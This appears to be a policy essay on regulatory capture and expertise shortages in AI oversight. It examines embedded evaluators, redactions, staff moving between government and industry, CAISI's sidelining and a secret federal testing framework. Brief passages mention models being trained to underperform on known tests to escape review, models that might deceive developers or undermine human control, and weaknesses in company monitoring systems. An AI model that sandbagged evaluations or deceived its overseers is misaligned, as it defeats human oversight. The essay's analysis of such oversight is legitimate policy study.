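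In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner described how information capture works. American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule and be ready to defend their response in court, but the law doesn't limit how much anyone can send. A company can submit thousands of pages of technical material, all of which may be accurate. Officials then spend their time working through it, and consumer or environmental groups with few specialists stop trying to keep up. When Wagner and two colleagues studied 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution, they found that industry had sent about 80 per cent of the comments and public interest groups about 4 per cent.

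Cultural capture works through shared outlook, status and friendship, without bribes or threats. James Kwak, another law professor, developed the idea to explain financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He suggested that officials more readily adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. An official who trained in the same laboratory as a company's safety researchers and sees them at weekends may unknowingly come to share their idea of acceptable risk.

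*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to an outcome against the public interest. This excludes bad rules that officials wrote on their own, as well as lobbying that fails or improves a rule. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter also asks for evidence that the industry intended the change. Cultural capture rarely meets that test, because it can happen without anyone intending it.

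A company engineer might tell an AI Office official that a common test of hacking ability is worthless because new models recognise it. If the engineer is right, dropping the test improves enforcement, even though it also saves the company money. But if the test was sound, dropping it on the company's advice leaves the public less protected, and the charge of capture is fair. The official can reduce this risk by asking someone with no stake in the answer or by requesting data that others can check, but must know enough to recognise that the advice is worth checking.

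*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites this gap in knowledge as a reason AI regulation is prone to capture, and warns that hasty lawmaking may make the problem worse. That warning is reasonable for badly prepared laws, but under a voluntary framework, the company can interpret the rule without consulting an official.

### Interviews with AI policy experts

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each about how the AI industry influences American policy. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them European. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

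| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who advise policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for prestigious people and companies | 7 |
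| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none, whereas Stigler's theory would have predicted strict rules that protect large companies. Most also thought American AI policy had not been captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

The counts measure how often interviewees mentioned a channel, which may have little to do with how much it changed policy. The researchers showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which probably prompted some answers. They also found some interviewees through referrals, so people with similar views may be overrepresented. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether a company has harmed it. The interviews took place before companies made the Seoul commitments, so they contain no evidence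 about how anyone interprets the frontier safety frameworks that followed.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, for 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture and found 249 instances. Among the most common were companies' efforts to shape public debate, and violations and contested readings of laws on subjects such as copyright and privacy. They did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and a company can break copyright law without influencing any official. News reports also cover lawsuits and public campaigns much better than they cover an engineer's private advice to a regulator.

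### Staff who change employers

The Carnegie report on California's AI safety law, by Ziosi and colleagues, came out in November 2026. According to the notes beside the contributors' names, several had already changed jobs:

- Michael Chen, one of the 13 authors, is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another author, is now at Anthropic. He had also co-led the 2025 state report that proposed the "trust but verify" approach.
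- Dean Ball, one of five outside advisers, is now at OpenAI. He had earlier helped to write the White House's AI Action Plan.
- Two more authors are now at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports a lot of AI safety work.

California and the companies that have to comply with the law each gain someone who has studied it closely. According to the notes, the contributors finished their work before moving, but the notes don't include when they began to discuss their new jobs. Nothing in them suggests that a prospective employer affected the text, which calls for stronger checks on companies. The notes do show that the field is so small that the same few people can help design a rule, enforce it and work for a company it covers.

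Research on other officials gives a better idea of how such moves can affect their work. Patent examiners apply a general standard to technical evidence when they decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found mostly the opposite. Those who later left for private law firms had generally obtained tougher results, perhaps because winning difficult cases impressed future employers. An AI official might impress a developer either by finding a serious flaw in its model or by being easy to work with.

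The best-known European case is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models that companies such as Mistral build, and proposed codes of conduct instead. O had argued publicly against strict rules. But France might have taken the same position without him, because it wanted a successful national AI company. The final AI Act did include binding duties for such models.

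Some people leave a company for government and later return to a role at the company. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI and later headed AI safety at CAISI, had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation by September 2026. His appointment gives OpenAI's board a respected safety researcher and gives the company someone who knows how the government tests models. A rule barring officials from such posts would probably make people like him less willing to enter government.

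### Engineers, training and explanations

Companies can also lend their people to the government. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on using commercial technology. They came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer. The Army gets advice it could not otherwise afford, but the advisers' companies sell, or may want to sell, to the armed forces. There is no public evidence that their advice has changed how the Army interprets a safety rule.

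Training is cheaper and reaches more people. In August 2025 the GSA announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for one dollar each, and OpenAI offered training with it. A course like this can teach a caseworker to write better instructions and spot obvious errors, but it is unlikely to teach the agency's contract officers how to test whether a competing product is safer, or when to stop using ChatGPT. Staff who have learned about AI from one supplier may treat that supplier's tests and vocabulary as standard. If that also led to worse decisions, it would be a mild form of cultural capture.

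Officials may also rely entirely on the companies to explain a rule. A White House official told Curi that companies have the most expertise and understand what the White House's voluntary framework for AI developers requires. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. The official complained that the leading companies had not agreed on anything and needed a consensus on what they wanted. If they also disagree about what the framework requires, someone in government would have to decide which of them is right.

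Even a company that wants to inform the public has to choose what to tell it. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Brittney Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Reports of that length can overwhelm readers, much as Wagner described, although Anthropic publishes so much partly because outsiders have asked for more information.

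A skilled reader can still find the weak points. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A reader without experience of such surveys would probably have accepted the result.

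### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Amodei's remark about choosing what to include comes from an essay of 12 September 2026, in which he proposed a partial solution. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that this was the first step in a plan to slow AI development, and that Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators would see what the company's own risk teams see and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

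Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how a company uses a model internally and whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo is an evaluator that does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the proposal. But its argument is sound, because a tester who receives the finished model a few days before release can't observe how the company behaved during the previous six months.

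The same closeness could weaken the evaluators' judgement. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants auditors to have access to people above all, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo's two views are compatible, but together they mean that auditors have the difficult job of getting to know staff well enough to learn what happened without growing too close to report it.

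Amodei compared his proposal with the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but that precedent supports Chiodo and Edwards. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Although these supervisors had legal powers and government salaries, Beim reported that those inside the banks had become too deferential, and one person he interviewed said that capture set in within three weeks. The American nuclear regulator also keeps inspectors at power plants, but limits how long each can stay at one site.

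Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge:

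| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Time | Ongoing | Four months, with a team of six |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Apollo publishes two reports |
| What the company may redact | Security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
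| What it may not redact | A finding, merely because it is unfavourable | A finding, merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo has also agreed to publish information from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But if an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a test to meet a deadline, and no document mentioned it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

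### The dispute over redactions

Chiodo objected to Anthropic's right to redact as soon as Amodei proposed it. He said a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic could reply that no company would let outsiders read its training methods if those outsiders were free to publish them, and that some details could help an attacker.

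METR published its first assessment under the new access on 5 November. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported its main conclusion, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. The company had just called for a slowdown, so the right to redact did not stop METR from publishing an awkward finding.

Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is hard to avoid in such an assessment, because the best evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a detailed account of how, which a competitor would also want. Even if Anthropic redacts in good faith, the public may therefore lose the evidence it most needs.

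METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by its models and found them justified on balance. In both cases readers had to trust METR's account, because nobody outside the two organisations could see the redacted passages.

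Secrecy also makes it harder for others to learn to apply the rules. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verification and auditing has run ahead of the science. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. In her view, nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR, one of the few organisations whose judgement outsiders have to trust. When METR decides how redacted evidence bears on Anthropic's threshold, a government engineer can't study the reasoning and apply it to another company.

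### METR's ties to the companies it evaluates

METR therefore needs a reputation for independence, and its critics think it has too many personal connections to deserve one. It disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

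Critics have also pointed to particular relationships. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, which METR examined, is married to Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR said it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. If so, he was not responsible for OpenAI while his wife investigated it. He could already have been discussing the post during the investigation, but no public evidence shows that he was.

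Gyges raises three further objections, the first about money. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth millions of dollars. Its parent organisation received grants from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving. But METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the funder meant the money for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

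An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so the free access is partly unavoidable. The donors' shares are a more serious concern, because their charity could in theory suffer if a harsh report harmed Anthropic. But METR has other supporters. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its updates page, and is unlikely to depend on any single grant.

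The second objection is about staffing. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, and not all of them evaluate models. At the $300,000 a year assumed earlier for each specialist, $71 million would pay for more than 230 years of work, although METR also has to pay for computing. A lack of money is therefore probably not what keeps it small. It has to find people who can understand a frontier developer's research but are willing to work elsewhere.

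The third objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss a government supervisor for writing a critical report. METR's staff know they could lose the best access any outsider has ever had, and this could make them cautious even if no one at Anthropic threatens them.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar connections across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member organisation once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the standard is lenient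 about family and friends and can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

These are opportunities for cultural capture, but METR's published work does not suggest that it has been captured. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, disagreed with the company about the threshold for automated research and found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their models. But most of this happened before METR had employee-like access, and its researchers may find it harder to be critical after a year at Anthropic's offices. Readers also can't tell from published criticism which questions METR chose not to ask.

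A comparison with a less connected evaluator would help, if both had the same access and examined the same claim, but there are few candidates. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Accenture is outside the social circle that worries METR's critics, but it has a business reason to please Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Anthropic's models to large organisations, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees.

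### Boeing and the 737 MAX

American aviation has relied on company employees for much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft meets its safety rules, and for decades it has delegated part of this work to manufacturers' own engineers. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, or about one for every 33 Boeing employees doing this work.

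Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. Important FAA officials did not learn of the change.

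Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor feature. It would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the FAA had required simulator training for pilots of the new aircraft. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. The group had removed MCAS from its report, so airline manuals did not mention it. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

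The case meets the test for capture better than any AI case described here. The public was clearly worse off, the company stood to gain, and investigators could trace how its account of the software affected the FAA's decisions. Skill was only part of the problem, since even an experienced FAA engineer with an outdated description of MCAS would have assessed the wrong system. An evaluator inside an AI company could make the same mistake if the company changed a model or its safeguards and told only some of the people involved.

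Pressure on the delegated employees is the other warning for AI companies. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later published, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. These employees knew the aircraft well, but Boeing controlled their pay and promotions. The specialists at Anthropic who draft its Risk Reports are in a similar position. METR's staff are not, because Anthropic does not pay them, although it does control their access.

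Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The FAA can ground an aircraft, while METR can only publish its opinion. The FAA also applies detailed criteria that engineers developed over decades, including rules about what may happen when a single part fails, and nobody has equivalent criteria for a model that might deceive its developers. Before the MAX, American airlines had become extremely safe while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work, so the crashes are better evidence against weak oversight of delegation than against delegation itself.

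In 2020, Congress kept the system that lets company employees act on the FAA's behalf but changed its terms. The FAA now has to approve each of these employees, and the law penalises managers who interfere with their work. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has to rely on whatever protection the company has agreed to in its contract.

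## Whether the shortage of skilled people is what holds the rules back

METR's evaluators at Anthropic are skilled and have access for now, but they have no legal right to stay or to make the company act on what they find. Hiring more of them would not change that. So even if skilled people are rare, that may not be why AI safety rules have little effect.

### The argument in four premises

The scarcity argument runs as follows:

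1. A general rule changes nothing about a particular AI system until someone works out what it requires of that system.
2. Working this out well takes skills that few people have.
3. These skills are scarcer than anything else a check requires, such as access to the system, legal authority and reliable methods.
4. More skilled people would therefore make the rules bite harder, meaning that companies and agencies would change more of what they do.

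Most of the disagreement is about whether skills are scarcer than access, authority and methods. Even if skilled people are rare, hiring more of them would not produce more contracts or audits if the work is held up by a lack of access, authority or methods.

### Whether rules need interpretation to change conduct

Careful drafting can reduce the need for interpretation, as the fixed formula in New York City's hiring law does, but someone skilled still has to write the formula. A harder objection to answer is that a government can change a company's conduct without interpreting any rule.

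In mid-June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few "trusted partners", whom officials approved one by one. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported both events in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Five Democratic senators then asked the White House what criteria it used to assess models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

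Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the White House was in effect running a "soft compliance" system. Participation is voluntary in name, but she thinks companies cannot refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security.

Both companies changed their plans within weeks because they faced a powerful government, even though nobody outside could point to the rule that officials had applied. So a company can sometimes be made to act without anyone interpreting a rule. Interpretation matters more for whether the company does the right thing. Someone in the government judged these models too dangerous for general release, and if that judgement was poor, customers lost useful products for nothing. A rule meant to treat similar models alike also needs someone who can tell which models are similar.

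### Whether interpretation takes rare skills

Much of the work that public bodies have done badly was fairly ordinary, including New York City's checks on employers and the Australian department's check of Deloitte's references. Agencies may therefore be able to do more with their specialists by giving them fewer routine tasks.

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100 test reports a year from software vendors. A clerk with a checklist can return every report that lacks a date, a sample size or an error rate. If 60 reports fail this check, the agency's only statistician starts with 40 to read instead of 100. More will arrive as vendors correct their reports, but the statistician no longer has to ask for missing numbers.

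This works less well for frontier models. A clerk can see that a developer tested a model's hacking ability, but not whether the model had enough time and the right tools to show what it could do, because a weak test can produce as tidy a report as a strong one. So rare skills are needed for some of the most important checks, but for a smaller share of all checks than the scarcity argument suggests.

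### A small model of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the one input that limits the total, so that adding more of any other input makes no difference. Suppose a public body checks frontier models, and the number of checks it can complete in a year is the smallest of three numbers:

- the checks its staff have time for
- the models that companies let it examine
- the models that it has authority to check.

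Suppose a body that checks AI models has 40 specialists who each spend 1,500 hours a year on checks, or 60,000 hours in total. If one check takes 6,000 hours, they have time for 10 a year. But if companies grant access to only six models, the body completes six checks, and doubling its staff would not raise that number.

The table adds a mandate that covers 12 models. All the numbers are illustrative.

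| Situation | Staff time allows | Access allows | Authority allows | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 staff, 6 models open | 10 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 80 staff, 6 models open | 20 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 40 staff, 14 models open | 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 80 staff, 14 models open | 20 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 staff, 6 models open | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

When companies have opened six models, a body with 40 staff needs 24 people to check them, and the other 16 have no model to examine. Once companies open 14 models, staff time becomes the limit, and each additional check requires four more people. After 12 checks, the mandate becomes the limit and more hiring doesn't help. A shortage of people can therefore hold a body back one year and not the next, even if the number of specialists in the country stays the same.

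Real checks are less rigid than this. The 16 spare people could join the work on the six open models, raising the time spent on each to 10,000 hours. With more time, reviewers may find something they would otherwise miss. Skill can also make up for some missing access. METR, for example, found weaknesses in Anthropic's survey by reading the company's report.

Access also saves staff time. If access to a company's logs and interviews with its engineers cut a check from 6,000 hours to 4,000, the same 40 people have time for 15 checks instead of 10. When an agency says it has too few staff, part of the problem may be that its specialists lack access and spend months reconstructing what a company could have told them in a week.

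The model also assumes that someone knows how to do the check. If no reliable test exists, more hours of testing will not produce a sound result. A completed check also protects people only if someone with power acts on it.

### How Washington bypassed CAISI

CAISI had skilled people and completed tests in 2026, but it had little say in what followed. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical specialists in Washington. In May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reports that the department removed the description of these agreements from its website the same month, without explanation.

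CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do and later held technical meetings with the company. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence in the president's circle. It involved Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, and David Sacks, who had earlier led White House policy on AI, as well as several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

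The government had just used its power over the companies, but the specialists in CAISI did not share that power, because nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to them. With twice as many evaluators, CAISI could have tested the models more thoroughly, but the same officials could still have ignored the results.

In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. CAISI cannot give orders, so publishing is an important source of its influence. When a worrying result is published, customers, journalists and other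 governments can respond to it even if officials ignore it.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the restriction in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's published work helps outside researchers and businesses, citing its findings on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The published tests also help other people learn how to evaluate models, so withholding them probably adds to the skills shortage.

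Another possible explanation for CAISI's small role is that the administration preferred experts at other agencies. The executive order, signed on 2 June, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Budd himself praised the NSA's cybersecurity expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

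That explanation fits the new testing process better than it fits the decisions in June. Transformer names no NSA specialist among the people who settled Anthropic's case. The NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks also would not replace CAISI's work on other dangers, such as biological weapons.

### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

People who turn rules into contracts and audits also need the text of those rules. The June order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their most advanced models before release. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went over it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and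 Nvidia.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, and that the order did not require publication. The framework was expected to let the government see models up to 30 days before release and to set terms for confidentiality and security. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

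According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the plan exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify. In the bottleneck model, this exemption reduces the number of AI models the government has authority to check, however many people it employs. The director of the NSA decides which closed models are covered. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

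Interpreting a phrase like "state-of-the-art" takes skill. But even a university researcher who has spent ten years testing software for security flaws cannot tell whether a model crosses a threshold she is not allowed to read, and adding more researchers like her would not change that.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the framework, and it sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI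 Testing Framework*.

In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list:

| Record | Length | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential advice within government |
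| Draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners for a model | 46 pages | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons by 6 November. The national-security reason is surprising for the framework itself. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and the exemption the government now relies on covers only classified information. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the August description may have been wrong.

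There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. Hackers could use a list of the companies with early access to a powerful model to choose targets. These reasons are less convincing for keeping secret the framework's legal basis or what a company agrees to do when it joins.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can interpret a rule, because only officials and the participating companies can learn how it works. The government may later have to recruit from those companies' staff, who are among the few people with experience of the rule. If the rule were public, academics, lawyers and journalists could study it at no cost to the government, and some of them would find mistakes. Publishing the seven pages would let people who can already test frontier models use that skill, though it would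 not train anyone new to do so.

### Expertise that does not yet exist

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue that a government's specialists might not know how to check general-purpose AI used in police work, even if the government had enough staff, full access, clear authority and a public text.

Police guidance often says that experts should evaluate an AI system before officers use it. Relins and Birks think this is reasonable for a narrow tool, such as one that matches faces, because experts have criteria for a correct answer, tested methods for counting errors and findings from earlier uses. They argue that experts have none of these for a general-purpose model that summarises case files or drafts intelligence reports, and that no group of people has practical experience of solving this problem. For these models, the guidance therefore relies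 on "expertise that does not yet exist".

They give several reasons to distrust the available tests. In one study they cite, language models passed standard tests for bias but still associated race with crime and weapons when researchers tested them indirectly, and these associations affected the models' later decisions. In another, models wrote code that passed automatic checks but was often unfit for use. Code is one of the easiest outputs to test, so a written assessment of a suspect is likely to be harder to test.

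The usual alternative is to have a person check each output. Relins and Birks object that an officer can find what a summary of a long file leaves out only by reading the file, and the police bought the system to save officers from doing that.

If they are right, hiring more experts would get a police force more opinions but would not make any of them reliable. This challenges the scarcity argument more strongly than a lack of access or authority does, because a legislature can grant access and authority in a single law but cannot create a valid test by passing one.

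But the argument seems too sweeping for some tasks. Suppose a police force wants to use a model to summarise domestic violence files. It could take 300 closed cases and ask two experienced officers to separately list the facts in each file that matter for the victim's safety. It could then count how often the model's summaries leave out one of those facts. That would give an error rate for this task, even though the summaries are free text.

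The officers' lists would also show where the method stops working. If the officers agree on nearly all the facts, the force has a usable standard, but if they agree on only half, it has no settled idea of a good summary, and a larger team of AI specialists could not supply one. Relins and Birks would add that the result might not apply to another task or to the next version of the model. That is a fair point, but it means the force would have to repeat the test often. Repeating it takes skilled people, so a lack of methods can lead to a shortage of staff.

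Evaluators are also better at finding weaknesses in a safeguard than at ruling them out, because one successful attack reveals a weakness but even a thousand failed attacks do not show that there are none. The UK AI Security Institute has found many weaknesses in frontier models, yet Relins and Birks note that in 2024 the institute said tests could not give confident assurance that a system was safe. More people with today's skills could therefore find more faults, but they could not certify that a model has no serious ones, and some voluntary frameworks depend on claims close to that.

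Relins and Birks think the gap can be closed. They want police forces to pause their use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed tests for particular tasks and gathered enough findings, which they call a "concrete and achievable standard". Meeting it would take skilled researchers, so a shortage of them could still hold the rules back. But hiring people to invent tests may take years to produce results, compared with months for hiring people to apply existing ones. More staff would not remove all of that delay, because researchers studying whether AI summaries lead officers to make worse decisions have to wait to see what happens to the people in those cases.

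### Whether skilled bodies win authority

Supporters of the scarcity argument can reply that skill helps a body gain access and authority. If it repeatedly finds problems that others missed, ministers start to ask its advice and companies have a reason to show it their models. Hiring specialists would then increase its influence as well as the number of checks it can do.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best example, since it is larger than CAISI but equally unable to compel companies. Transformer reports that it appears to have more influence across its government. It contributes to the work of regulators and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

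But the government gave the institute a large budget and unusual freedom to hire before it had tested anything. That political support may have produced both its skilled staff and its influence. If so, another government could copy the institute's staffing and its ministers could still ignore the results.

CAISI's experience supports the same conclusion. It was losing influence even though its specialists were well regarded. Its small size may have been part of the problem, since a centre with 200 people would have had more contacts in other departments and more results to show them. But a larger staff would not have removed the White House's hostility to Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that with the $20 million a year proposed in a bill before Congress, CAISI could do much the same work as it does now, but "maybe a little bit better, and a little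 bit more".

A body that loses influence can also lose staff. ABC News reports that people have left CAISI but does not explain why. Researchers who can earn several times as much elsewhere have less reason to stay if they are not allowed to publish their findings and officials do not use them.

In October, the White House planned to transfer three senior officials from the centre to work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. An official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leadership closer to decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The transfer could test how much closeness to power matters, because it would bring specialists nearer to the people with authority without increasing the number of specialists.

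Some people expect this to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, but critics told ABC News that officials might alter or play down its findings to please the industry. If the government's next decisions follow the test results more closely, the centre's distance from the White House was probably part of the earlier problem. Outsiders will find this hard to judge while the results remain secret.

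The EU's AI Office may provide a clearer test, because its authority grew in August 2026, months before most of its additional staff are due. It soon used its new powers to send companies formal requests for information, so a lack of authority had been one obstacle. If it starts evaluating models itself only after the new specialists arrive, a shortage of skilled people will be a likely explanation for the delay, although the office will also have had more time to prepare.

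## Ways to get more, or more independent, interpretation

Governments can respond to a shortage of interpreters by employing more of them, by writing rules that leave less to interpret, or by having private firms or AI models do some of the work. They can also change who hires and pays auditors, which doesn't add auditors but may make their findings more honest.

### Paying and training public experts

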